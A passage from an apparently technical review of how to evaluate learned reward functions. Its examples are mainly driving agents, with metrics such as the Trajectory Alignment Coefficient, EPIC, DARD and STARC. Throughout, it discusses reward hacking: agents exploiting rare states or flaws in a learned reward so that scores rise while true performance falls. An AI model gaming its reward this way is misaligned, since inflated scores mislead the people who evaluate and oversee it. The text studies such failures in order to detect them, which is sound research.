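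Each wrong sign is an error of 2 points, so a network that gives the wrong sign on 3 percent of frames has an ε of 0.06. With C at 1, regret is at most 0.12 per frame. But an agent that raises the share of steep-angle frames from 1 percent to 30 percent has a C of at least 30. The limit on regret is then at least 3.6, which guarantees nothing because average rewards can differ by at most 2. If the agent reaches a frame that never appears in the data, there is no limit.

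If the data include everything an agent might do, a small enough error guarantees low regret. How small depends on the data, and no error is small enough for every data set, because some leave enough rare frames for an agent to exploit. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) makes a related point about language models. It treats the learned reward as a mixture of true quality and an irrelevant feature that the training data happened to reward. In a small example, it shows that training can lower the share of acceptable answers even though the reward had looked predictive.

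### Stopping early and staying near familiar behaviour

The simplest response to these results is to optimize less. Gao and colleagues' curves support this, because the gold score nearly always rises before it falls. But an evaluator can't tell from the learned reward that the peak has passed, and so needs another measure to know when to stop. A training length that worked for one agent may also fail for another, since some of the failures in traffic appeared suddenly when the agent's network grew.

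Researchers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. At a given distance from the starting policy, it raised the learned reward without measurably improving the gold score. The penalty therefore made the learned reward a less accurate measure of performance, although Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

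Tien and colleagues tried a different penalty, for visiting states unlike those in the reward's training data. They trained a second network to recognise such states and tested four penalty strengths, none of which helped. The agents exploited the penalty network as well, and their performance got even worse.

Distance from a trusted policy is also an unreliable warning sign. Pan and colleagues tested detectors that compared an agent's actions with those of an agent known to behave acceptably. Across five tasks, the detectors gave the bad agent a higher alarm score than the acceptable one 45 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Each detector fell below 60 percent on at least one task.

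The theory offers more modest guarantees. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes judging a substitute reward against a base policy, such as typical human driving. The substitute must correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and it counts as hackable if maximizing it leads to worse results than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and proves that, under its assumptions, an agent that maximizes a repaired reward does at least as well as the base policy. This guarantee would be valuable for safety, but it is weak evidence of skill because an agent could meet it without driving any better than the base policy.

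### Fresh labels

In their Atari experiments, Ibarz and colleagues found that agents kept exploiting the learned reward only when it was frozen. With continued labelling, the game score sometimes dropped for a while as the learned reward rose, especially when the labels contained mistakes. But as the agent began to exploit a loophole, clips of that behaviour appeared in the comparisons, and the new labels marked it as bad. Similarly, Christiano and colleagues' Pong agent sometimes learned to rally endlessly when all the comparisons came from the beginning of training.

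Gao and colleagues calculated how much fresh labels should help if α and β stay the same after each round and the distances add up. Training over a distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward for each round, would raise the final gold score by βd log k. At the distance where training on a single reward would bring the gold score back to zero, relabelling once at the halfway point would instead give a score about 1.9 times the single-reward peak. They did not test this prediction, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become too short.

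Tien and colleagues found less benefit from fresh labels in a preliminary experiment with the reaching task. In each of 50 rounds, they sampled ten runs of the robot arm, compared them with each other and with the older data, and updated both the reward and the agent. The reward remained accurate on test data, but the agent still performed badly. They do not establish why the result differs from the Atari one, so fresh labels seem promising but can't yet be relied on to fix the problem.

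Relabelling also complicates the score. If the reward network changes during training, different versions of it score different points on the training curve, and the curve can rise because the network now gives higher rewards for the same driving. Ibarz and colleagues also rescaled their network's output every 100,000 steps, which would make raw totals from different stages hard to compare. An evaluator can make the scores comparable by saving the drives and scoring them all with the final network. But that network has learned alongside the agent, so its score is not independent evidence.

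### Scoring with a second reward

An evaluator can instead train a second reward network on separate data and use it only for scoring. Hilleli and El-Yaniv did something close to this in their experiment with a fifth of the labels, but one of the two agents had trained on the network that scored both.

How much a second network helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. An agent might spend 50 percent of its time in the lane, 30 percent in places that the first network mistakes for the lane, and 20 percent elsewhere. Its true average reward would be 0, but the first network would give it 0.6. The table shows the second network's score if it makes mistakes only in the places that the first network gets wrong.

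| Share of the exploited frames that the second network also gets wrong | Second network's score |
|---|---|
| 3 percent | 0.02 |
| 50 percent | 0.30 |
| 100 percent | 0.60 |

A second network would expose almost all of the inflation in the score if its mistakes were unrelated to the first network's, but if it shared those mistakes, it would produce a similarly inflated score and make the evaluator more confident in the result. A large gap between the two scores is therefore strong evidence that something is wrong, while close agreement could mean that both are right or that both are wrong in the same way.

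Separately trained reward networks are likely to share mistakes, because the people who judge for them can have the same bias. In Pong and Breakout, Ibarz and colleagues found that their human judges cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the learned reward sometimes favored dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. A second network trained on new labels from judges with the same habit would probably reward this too.

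A second dataset can also have the same gaps as the first. If the spoon always comes from the front in both sets of feeding examples, neither set shows what happens behind the head. Tien and colleagues trained feeding rewards on 780, 7,140 and 52,326 comparisons, and each reward scored the agent trained on it higher than the far better agent trained on the true reward. This only suggests that the rewards share a gap, because none of them was used to score the agents trained on the others. Two networks that receive the same camera image will also lack the same information about what is outside it, however many labels they are trained on.

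There is little direct evidence on scoring agents with a second reward. Gao and colleagues scored their agents with a separate reward model, which revealed the decline that the training reward did not show. But their smaller reward models had learned from that model's labels, so its scores were correct by definition. Gao and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to real human judgements, partly because reward models are substantially correlated with each other.

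An evaluator can reduce the overlap by using different judges, different roads and a different type of network, and by including labels from the finished agents' own drives. The evaluator should also avoid using the second network to choose which version of an agent to keep. Gao and colleagues found that selecting answers by a learned reward, without any training, eventually lowered the gold score if best-of-n sampling was taken far enough. Choosing among five saved versions would do far less damage than choosing among thousands of answers, but the winning score would still be slightly too high. Scoring the chosen agent again on new drives removes the error due to lucky drives, but not the error due to the network's mistakes.

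## Testing a reward against human judgements of whole drives

A second reward network can share the first one's mistakes, so a stronger check is to compare the reward with people's judgements of whole drives. In the simplest version, people judge which of two drives is better. If they agree but the better drive does not have the higher return, the reward is flawed as a measure of driving, however well it reproduces labels of single frames. Knox and colleagues proposed this test for autonomous driving and applied it to other researchers' published rewards.

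The test is useful because people can often compare two drives even when they can't put a number on either. A single wrong ordering proves that the reward has a flaw but doesn't show how serious it is. Ranking a crash above a safe arrival is far more serious than misordering two smooth drives, which may hardly matter. The test doesn't apply to pairs that people disagree about.

### Crashes that outscore a parked car

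Knox and colleagues surveyed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and studied 10 of them closely, mostly by asking the authors for missing details. They then compared two imaginary drives, one in which the car never leaves its parking space and one in which it drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They assumed that everyone with a stake would prefer the parked car.

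They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of the nine gave the crash the higher return. They did not discount these returns, although nearly all the papers used a discount in training.

A reward from a 2019 paper by Jianyu Chen and others shows how this can happen. A car moving at 5 metres per second earns 5 points for its speed at each step of a tenth of a second, and loses 0.1 for the time taken. A collision subtracts 10 points, which the car can earn back in about 0.2 seconds of ordinary driving. A parked car earns nothing for speed and loses 0.1 points at every step.

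### How much risk a reward allows

The other two rewards put the parked car above the crash, but an ordering doesn't show how much risk of crashing a reward allows. To measure this, Knox and colleagues calculated indifference points. Suppose a driver completes a trip with probability p and otherwise crashes. The indifference point is the p at which the expected return of driving equals the return of staying parked:

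G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash).

For example, suppose a successful trip has a return of +10, a parked car 0 and a crash −20. Driving and staying parked have the same expected return when the probability p of a successful trip satisfies 10p − 20(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = 2/3. Almost nobody would accept a crash on one trip in four on a real road, but a driver with that crash rate has an expected return of 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 20 = 2.5, which is higher than the return for staying parked.

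The indifference point can also be expressed as a distance between crashes. At p = 2/3, the car completes two trips for every crash, and the crashed trip covers half the route, so the car travels 2.5 route lengths per crash. On a 10 km route, that is one crash every 25 km.

One of the two rewards that passed the parked-car test was for crossing intersections. It gives +1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every fifth of a second, so a car that waits out a 20-second limit has a return of −1. Ignoring the small time penalty during a crossing, trying to cross has a higher expected return than waiting as long as fewer than 2/11 of attempts, or about 18 percent, end in a crash.

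Knox and colleagues compared these distances with the accident rates of American drivers. Even under the most cautious of the nine rewards, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old would score higher by driving than by staying parked. Their estimate of the teenager's crash rate is rough, because they multiplied the age group's rate of police-reported collisions by 37 to allow for alcohol, but an error in it is unlikely to account for a factor of 2,000.

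Knox and colleagues exempt one reward from this comparison because its task was a racing video game, which they say real-world safety standards should not govern. That reward is also one of the seven that ranked the crash above the parked car, so excluding it leaves six out of eight. An evaluator of a racing game could still use the method with a different standard, by asking racing drivers what chance of spinning off they would accept for a likely gain of one place and comparing their answer with the reward's indifference point.

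Some designers keep collision penalties low because a clumsy agent may learn from a high penalty that the best policy is not to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy, or beginning with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. A reward used only for scoring needs neither remedy, since no agent learns from it.

### The other checks, and which ones suit learned rewards

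Knox and colleagues propose eight checks, including the ordering test and the indifference test. They treat failure on any of the first four in the table as evidence of a problem, and failure on the others as a warning. The last column shows how each check could apply to a learned reward.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Use on a learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward encourages a way of driving instead of measuring outcomes | Difficult, because the network outputs a single number |
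| Preference ordering | The worse of two drives has the higher return | Works directly |
| Indifference points | The reward allows more or less risk than people would | Works, with some care over scale and length |
| Learnable loopholes | Trained agents show a pattern of bad behaviour that raises their return | Works once an agent has trained |
| Missing attributes | An outcome people care about has no effect on the return | Compare drives that differ only in that outcome |
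| Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same outcome | Difficult, because there are no separate terms |
| Trial-and-error design | Designers adjusted the reward until the agent behaved well | Applies if researchers relabel and retrain until they like the result |
| Incomplete description | The publication omits the reward, discount, ending conditions or step length | Applies, and should include the labelling instructions |

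All eight research groups that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had tuned the reward by trial and error, watching what their agent did. This can fit the reward to one algorithm and one length of training, which gives that algorithm an unfair advantage in later comparisons. Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, ending conditions and step length.

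People wrote these driving rewards by hand, so the seven failures don't show how often learned rewards fail. Knox and colleagues suggest that their checks could partly evaluate learned rewards too. The most suitable checks need only recorded drives and their returns. For example, an evaluator who suspects a loophole can take a drive that contains the bad behaviour, make the smallest edit that removes it, and compare the two returns.

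The steering agent's lane reward fails the ordering test. A car parked in the designated lane earns +1 in every frame, the same as a car driving along it. A car parked on the shoulder earns −1 in every frame and scores below one that drives in its lane and then crashes. These failures hardly matter in the steering study, where the controller held the car at 50 km/h, but they would rule out using the reward for driving in general.

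Rewards learned from comparisons need more care because they include an arbitrary constant, which can determine whether a short drive that ends in a crash scores higher than a long period spent parked. Using recordings of equal length avoids this problem.

Their scale is also a poor guide to risk. In the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two returns depends on how consistently people choose one drive over the other. Suppose 95 percent of people choose a successful trip over a parked car, and 99 percent choose the parked car over a crash. The fitted returns are then about +2.9 for success, 0 for parking and −4.6 for the crash, and the indifference point is 0.61. The reward would rank driving with a 39 percent chance of crashing above parking, although nobody was asked about risk. An evaluator who wants the reward to reflect people's attitude to risk has to ask them about gambles.

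### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

An evaluator with many pairs of drives needs a way to summarise the results. Muslimani (2024), in *Analyzing Reward Functions via Trajectory Alignment*, introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient for this purpose, and Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, developed its theory. Knox is one of the authors of the 2025 paper. The coefficient compares a person's preferences with the order of the returns, using a statistic called Kendall's tau-b:

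coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs that the person ranks in the same order as their returns, and Q is the number that the person ranks in the opposite order. X is the number of pairs tied only in their returns, and Y is the number tied only in the person's judgement. The coefficient is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

The table applies this test to five pairs of drives scored by the lane reward. Each drive lasts 100 frames, and its undiscounted return is in brackets.

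| Drive that people prefer | Other drive | Order of the returns |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in the lane (100) | Wanders across the road (−50) | Same |
| Leaves the lane briefly (80) | Spends half the time outside it (0) | Same |
| Enters the lane late (20) | Never enters it (−100) | Same |
| Drives straight along the lane (100) | Weaves within the lane (100) | Tied |
| Leaves the lane to avoid a wreck (40) | Stays in the lane and hits the wreck (100) | Opposite |

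Here P is 3, Q is 1, X is 1 and Y is 0, so the coefficient is 2/√(5 × 4), or about 0.45.

The result depends on how the evaluator calculates each drive's score. A different discount factor can reorder the drives, so an evaluator who plans to report average reward should also use it in the test. Multiplying the reward by a positive number does not change the order, nor does potential-based shaping if the drives are endless and the two drives in each pair start from the same distribution of states.

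The coefficient ignores how strongly people prefer one drive to the other. Suppose the lane reward ranked the pair with the wreck correctly but reversed the second pair, in which both cars merely leave the lane for a while. P, Q and X would not change, so the coefficient would still be 0.45, although most people would consider this a much better reward. An evaluator could report the most serious pairs separately, so that many correct judgements of lane position cannot offset a misjudged crash.

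Gambles can restore some information about the strength of preferences. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues (2025), a successful drive has a return of 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 90 percent chance of success and a 10 percent chance of a crash has an expected return of 4, which ranks it above the parked car, but a person would probably rank it below. If so, the two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, and the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Without the gamble it would be 1.

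The coefficient also does not reflect behaviour that is absent from the sample. Removing the wreck from the table of five pairs raises the coefficient from 0.45 to 0.87, and removing the weaving car as well raises it to 1. The coefficient rises because the sample loses drives that the reward scores wrongly, not because the reward has changed.

To reduce this risk, Muslimani and colleagues recommend a varied sample, which they generate by partly training agents on different rewards. In their test task, the coefficients from 12 trajectories correlated highly with those from 1,200. But in that task an agent looks for food and water on a four-by-four grid, and a driving game has far more ways to go wrong.

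Wang, Ou and colleagues, in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, show that a narrow sample can badly mislead. They took the correct reward for two simulated tasks and added a large bonus for an unrelated goal, such as holding a running robot at a certain height. In both tasks, the coefficient gave the altered reward and the correct reward the same perfect score of 1.00. They attribute this to the use of pairs, which they consider too coarse to separate good rewards from mediocre ones.

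The sample is at least as likely a cause. Every pair matched a drive from a well-trained agent with one from a half-trained agent, and neither agent had learned to pursue the extra goal. Including a few drives that did pursue it could have exposed the bonus. Wang and colleagues propose a measure that instead builds a graded series of policies between the two agents, and it scored the spoiled reward at about 0.5 in both tasks. Their measure seems more sensitive on this evidence, but they concede that a high score validates a reward only within the range of the trajectories supplied.

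### Does the coefficient help people design rewards?

In a study in the 2025 paper, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners repeatedly chose between two rewards for the grid task. They picked the reward that trained better agents 65 percent of the time without the coefficient and 93 percent of the time with it. The preferences came from the task's performance measure, so the study shows that the coefficient helps people use a ranking, but not that it captures human judgement.

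In a 2026 follow-up, Muslimani and colleagues gave 11 practitioners a harder task. Each participant set eight weights in the reward for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land on a pad. The weights covered factors such as engine use, crashing and progress towards the pad. One of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of video clips, and participants saw 15 of these pairs with the researcher's preferences. All participants could see the returns of both clips after every change of weights, and six also saw the coefficient.

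The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final reward. On average, the agents landed on the pad in 63 percent of attempts if the participant had seen the coefficient and in 20 percent if not. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042 in a one-sided test), and participants who had seen the coefficient also reported a lower workload.

The groups were very small, though. For the five participants without the coefficient, the mean success rate and its standard error were both 0.20. Since success rates lie between 0 and 1, that is possible only if one participant's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. If one more participant's reward had worked, the group's average would have doubled to about 40 percent. The result is encouraging, but the true benefit could be much smaller.

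### Training a reward on the coefficient

Even with the coefficient, participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average, so Muslimani and colleagues tried to automate the work. The coefficient itself is unsuitable for training because it stays constant until a pair changes order and then jumps. They replaced it with a smooth approximation called Soft-TAC. Let y be 1 if the person prefers drive 1 and −1 if the person prefers drive 2. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

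loss = 1 − average of y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂)).

Tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and α sets how steeply. As α grows, each correctly ordered pair contributes almost 1 to the average and each wrongly ordered pair almost −1, so the average approaches the coefficient.

Soft-TAC differs from the usual Bradley-Terry loss mainly in how it treats large errors. With α set to 1, if the preferred drive's return is 5 points below the other's, the slope of the Soft-TAC loss is about 0.0002, so the pair has almost no influence on training. The slope of the usual loss is 0.99. If the preferred drive is only half a point behind, the slope is 0.79 for Soft-TAC and 0.62 for the usual loss. Training with Soft-TAC therefore concentrates on pairs whose returns are close.

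This is an advantage if the hopeless pairs are mislabelled, but a bad reward can disagree just as strongly with a correct label. If most of the training data favour staying in the lane, a few pairs in which a driver rightly leaves it to avoid a wreck could have almost no effect on the reward. The coefficient is also no longer an independent check on the pairs used for training, so an evaluator needs to hold out other pairs.

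On three standard simulated tasks, Soft-TAC did better on average than the usual loss, but none of the differences in the main performance measures was statistically significant. In Lunar Lander, agents trained on its rewards landed on the pad in 70 percent of attempts, compared with 50 percent for the usual loss and 100 percent for the game's default reward.

The researchers also tested Soft-TAC in *Gran Turismo 7*. For fast driving they collected 56 solo drives by the game's built-in drivers and made 1,429 comparisons. They learned one weight, for progress along the track, and kept the rest of the reward fixed. They repeated the procedure six times for each loss and tested the resulting agents in all 552 cars.

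| Reward | Weight on progress | Average lap time | Laps not completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-TAC | 7.0 | 270.7 s | 1.2 |
| Usual loss | 0.5 | 277.7 s | 11.0 |
| Default reward | 1.0 | 276.0 s | 5.0 |

Soft-TAC was significantly better on both measures. But the researchers derived the preferences from lap times, so nobody judged the driving. The experiment is a sensible first test and shows that the loss can recover a goal that was already measurable, but not that it can capture what people mean by good driving when they have no lap times to go by.

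The experiments on aggressive and timid racing come closer to a task without a natural metric. The two Soft-TAC rewards produced clearly different driving styles, but their advantage over the usual loss was less clear. The aggressive agents left the track significantly more often than agents trained with the usual loss, without attempting significantly more overtakes or finishing significantly higher. The timid agents were more cautious than those trained on the default reward, but their differences from agents trained with the usual loss were not significant.

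These results come from only 118 comparisons and six repetitions. Muslimani and colleagues also graded the agents on much the same signs, such as collisions, that they had used to order the races. They chose which saved agents to test by how well each showed the intended style. They did this for every method, so the comparison between methods is fair, but the chosen agents may look more distinctive than typical ones. A panel of racing drivers who watched the races without knowing which reward had trained each agent would give a better test of style.

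### The whole ranking or the trained policy?

Researchers have traditionally tested a reward by training an agent on it and looking at the result. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill argued in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (September 2026) for checking how the reward ranks trajectories instead. Their method learns a reward without running the environment. Language models propose features to measure, such as the number of critically ill patients in a pandemic. The method then generates synthetic trajectories as lists of feature totals, collects preferences between them and learns how much weight to give each feature.

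They tested the learned rewards on three tasks: pandemic policy, insulin dosing and traffic control. For each task, they computed the coefficient on 500 simulated trajectories, using a known true reward as the standard. In one version of the insulin task, their method scored 0.85, while a language model that wrote a reward directly from the same description scored 0.27. The preferences came from the true reward or a language model, not from people, so it remains unclear whether people can sensibly compare invented trajectories that may be physically impossible.

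Part of their argument is that training an agent in these tasks takes substantial resources and that finding the best possible policy is infeasible. A poor result would also be ambiguous, because either the reward or the training could be at fault. Wang and colleagues make the same complaint and add that a flawed reward can look good if the agent exploits it.

A trained policy shows only which behaviour the reward ranks near the top, while the coefficient compares the reward with human judgements across the whole range of driving. Two rewards can share the same best policy and still rank worse driving differently, so a reward that trains an excellent driver could still put two learners in the wrong order. This matters when a reward is used to measure skill, because most of the drivers it scores will be neither perfect nor hopeless.

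The main objection to the coefficient is that it gives very little weight to the top of the ranking, which matters most when an agent trains on the reward. A sample of 500 drives contains 124,750 pairs. If a reward puts the worst drive first and orders the other 499 perfectly, only 499 pairs are wrong. The coefficient is then 0.992, even though an agent that maximizes this reward would try to imitate the worst drive in the sample.

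Similarly, in the robot experiments by Tien and colleagues, a reward for reaching a target ordered 96.6 percent of the test pairs correctly, yet the agent trained on it usually failed. Without ties, a reward that orders a share a of the pairs correctly has a coefficient of 2a − 1, so this reward had a coefficient of 0.93.

The sample that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used probably wouldn't reveal such a failure. Its trajectories came from successive stages of training on the true reward, so they show an agent getting better at the real task rather than exploiting mistakes in the learned reward. The paper says the coefficient is a strong measure if the trajectories are varied enough, but an evaluator can't easily know which exploits a sample is missing until an agent has found them.

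The choice therefore depends on how the evaluator will use the reward. If it will score human drivers who never see the reward, a high coefficient on drives like theirs is good evidence, and training an agent would add little. If the drivers include an agent that trained on the reward, the sample must contain that agent's drives, paired with drives by its rivals. In the reaching task, such pairs would probably have produced a negative coefficient, because the learned return was higher for the agent that usually missed the target.

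## Testing a learned reward against references, by inspection and by its uncertainty

An evaluator who already has a correct reward can compare a learned reward with it directly, without asking anyone to judge drives. Subtracting one from the other isn't enough, because two rewards can have very different values and still rank all drivers in the same order. One may be a positive multiple of the other, or may include potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each step.

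*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposes a distance called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which ignores both of these differences and requires no trained agent.

### Removing shaping, then correlating

The first step removes any shaping. For a move from state s to state s′ by action a, the adjusted reward is

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γE[R(s′, A, S′)] − E[R(s, A, S′)] − γE[R(S, A, S′)],

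where E is an average over randomly drawn actions A and states S and S′. A higher potential at s lowers R(s, a, s′), but it lowers the average reward for leaving s by the same amount, so subtracting that average cancels the effect. The second term does the same for s′, and the last term removes any constant.

The second step is to calculate the Pearson correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of moves. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfect agreement, 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

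Suppose a car is either in its lane or outside it, all four possible moves are equally common, and γ is 0.5. The reference reward is +1 for ending a move in the lane and −1 otherwise. A second reward is a copy of the reference with shaping added, using a potential of 2 in the lane and 0 outside. A third, flawed reward penalises the car for re-entering the lane.

| Move | Reference | Shaped copy | Flawed reward | Flawed reward after step one |
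|---|---|---|---|---|
| In lane → in lane | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.25 |
| In lane → outside | −1 | −3 | −1 | −1.25 |
| Outside → in lane | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.25 |
| Outside → outside | −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.25 |

In the shaped copy, moves that start in the lane average −1.5, moves that start outside average 0.5, and all four average −0.5. The adjusted reward for leaving the lane is −3 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = −1, the same as in the reference. The other three moves also return to their reference values, so the EPIC distance is 0. The flawed reward has a correlation of 0.83 with the reference and a distance of 0.29. Without the first step, the harmless shaped copy would also have a distance of 0.29.

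The reward network in the steering study rates one state at a time, so the first step only subtracts a constant from its output. If half the frames are in the lane and the network gives the wrong sign to a share e of both the in-lane and out-of-lane frames, its distance from the correct labels is √e. An error rate of 3 percent gives a distance of 0.17, and 34 percent gives 0.58.

### What a small distance guarantees

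Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret. If one agent is optimal for the learned reward and another is optimal for the reference reward, the first agent's return under the reference reward falls short of the second's by at most

16 × K × (size of the reference reward) × distance / (1 − γ).

K is the largest ratio of how often either agent makes any kind of move, at any point in a drive, to how often that move occurs in the sample. Like the earlier limit based on average error, the guarantee no longer holds if an agent makes a move that isn't in the sample.

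The guarantee is also loose. With γ at 0.9, lane returns range from −10 to 10, so regret can't exceed 20. Even if K and the size of the reward are both 1, the limit is 160 times the distance, which is less than 20 only for distances below 0.125. The steering network's distance of 0.17 would be too high. With K at 30, the distance would have to be below about 0.004. Actual regret may be far lower than the limit, so EPIC is probably more useful as a predictor than as a guarantee.

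The researchers tested its predictions in a simulated maze, where a point must move around a wall to reach a goal. They learned four rewards from synthetic data and calculated their distances from the true reward using moves from a random policy, an expert and a mixture of the two. They also built a deliberately misleading reward called Mirage, which is correct except near one remote spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal.

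| Reward | Distance, random moves | Distance, expert moves | Distance, mixture | True return after training on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
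| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

All three samples rank the four learned rewards in the same order. The two small distances correctly predicted good agents, both in the original maze and in a second maze with the wall in a different place. Judging the rewards only by the agents that inverse reinforcement learning produces alongside them would have been misleading, because those agents had true returns of −5.4 and −5.1, but new agents trained on the same rewards failed.

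The result for Mirage depends heavily on the sample. Random moves rarely reach the remote spot and expert moves almost never do, so with either sample Mirage appears closer to the true reward than any learned reward. A mixture of the two reaches the spot often enough to expose Mirage, because the expert moves get past the wall and the random moves stray from the goal. As with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, the sample should therefore include moves by the agent that trained on the reward.

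EPIC can detect differences between rewards that watching a trained agent would miss because they don't yet affect its behavior. In one small grid, two rewards had the same optimal route, but one had a much larger penalty for falling off the edge, and the EPIC distance between them was 0.27. On a slippery grid, the larger penalty would make a detour worthwhile, so the optimal routes would differ.

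### Rewards for impossible moves

EPIC removes shaping by averaging rewards over moves between randomly paired states, including moves that can't happen. A learned reward can give arbitrary values for impossible moves because its training data contained nothing similar. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot teleporting across a room.

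Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance or DARD, uses a model of the environment to predict which states can follow. The adjusted reward becomes

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γE[R(s′, A, S″)] − E[R(s, A, S′)] − γE[R(S′, A, S″)],

where S′ is a state that can follow s and S″ is one that can follow s′. The last term can still pair states that don't follow each other, but they are at least close together. The second step is the same as in EPIC.

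In a simulated robot arm task, agents trained on a reward learned from labels had an average true return of 82.3, while those trained on a reward learned from comparisons had 32.8. With random moves, EPIC gave the worse reward a smaller distance from the true reward, at 0.165 against 0.182. DARD ordered them correctly, with 0.050 for the better reward and 0.064 for the worse one. In another task, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls. EPIC gave the reward learned from labels a distance of 0.69, as if it were unrelated to the true reward, although agents trained on it performed well. DARD gave it 0.03. The gap in this second task probably overstates DARD's usual benefit, because Wulfe and colleagues chose inputs for the reward network that made it vulnerable to impossible moves.

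DARD assumes that the environment's dynamics will stay much the same, so unlike EPIC, it can't account for changes such as a slippery grid. It also works poorly when all the states an agent can reach in one step have nearly the same reward, because noise then dominates the comparison. This would probably be a problem for lane-keeping at ten frames a second, since one steering action rarely decides whether the car is in the lane in the next frame.

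*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduced a family of distances that also ignore how a reward varies across an action's possible outcomes, as long as its average stays the same. Suppose an action leads equally often to a dry or a wet stretch of road. One reward gives 1 on either stretch, while another gives 0 on the dry stretch and 2 on the wet one. The action is worth 1 on average under both rewards, so every policy has the same expected return, but the EPIC distance between the rewards can still be greater than zero.

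One STARC distance compares two rewards using any fixed policy, such as random steering. In each reward, it replaces the value for each action with the action's advantage, which is how much the expected return changes if the agent takes that action once before following the policy. It then divides each adjusted reward by its overall size and measures the distance between the results. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

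The guarantee is also better suited to a score than EPIC's original one, because it covers any two policies instead of only the optimal ones. If the learned reward ranks driver B at least as high as driver A, then B's return under the reference reward is lower than A's by at most

U × (best possible return − worst possible return) × distance,

where U is a constant for the environment and the chosen distance. Skalse and colleagues also prove a limit in the other direction. A large distance means that the learned reward seriously misjudges at least one pair of policies, although nobody may ever need to compare those two. Both results assume a finite number of states and actions.

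Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the comparable version of STARC. The improvement is useful but harder to obtain in large environments, where a neural network must estimate the fixed policy's returns. In a continuous robot arm task, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was about 0.9, although the correct value was 0. The estimates still ranked the five rewards in the expected order, so they could be used to compare rewards but not to support a numerical guarantee.

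Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) examine sparse samples in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*. They note that a ten-by-ten grid has at least 10,000 conceivable moves, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. They simulated a reward that should always be 0 after EPIC removes its shaping. It was always 0 when the sample included every move, but its standard deviation was 2.84 with about 33 percent of the moves missing and 7.36 with about 77 percent missing.

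Their own distance, SRRD, adds averages that rely mostly on moves in the sample. They report that rewards inferred from the same agent are closer together under SRRD than under EPIC or DARD, and rewards from different agents are further apart. This is a good test of whether a distance can distinguish agents, but it doesn't show whether any of the rewards captures good play.

### When there is no reference

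All of these distances require a reference reward, but tasks that call for a learned reward lack one. If someone could write down the correct reward for good driving, the evaluator could score agents with it directly. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) accept in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* that EPIC alone therefore gives little insight into how accurate learned rewards are in the real world.

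The distances are still useful for testing learning methods. Someone could repeat the steering study's labelling in an open simulator such as TORCS, where the car's position provides a reference, and measure how close the learned reward comes to it. A close match would support the method but would not validate the network that scored the *Assetto Corsa* agent.

Gleave and colleagues suggest two ways to test a learned reward without knowing the true one. One is to learn several rewards by different methods and trust the largest cluster, but the rewards may agree because they share mistakes, as two reward networks trained on similar data can. The other is to build a careful substitute reward from a large set of human data. If the substitute is within 0.05 of the true reward and a learned reward is within 0.10 of the substitute, the learned reward is within 0.15 of the true one, but someone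 still has to show that the substitute is that accurate.

A recorded human drive can also serve as a partial reference. In *Driving with Style*, Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019) learned rewards for a planner that chooses a test car's path from about 4,000 candidates at a time. The reward was a weighted sum of 12 features, such as acceleration, jerk and distance from the lane centre. They fitted the weights to human driving and then, on separate test roads, measured the combined difference in position and heading between the planner's chosen path and the path a person had driven.

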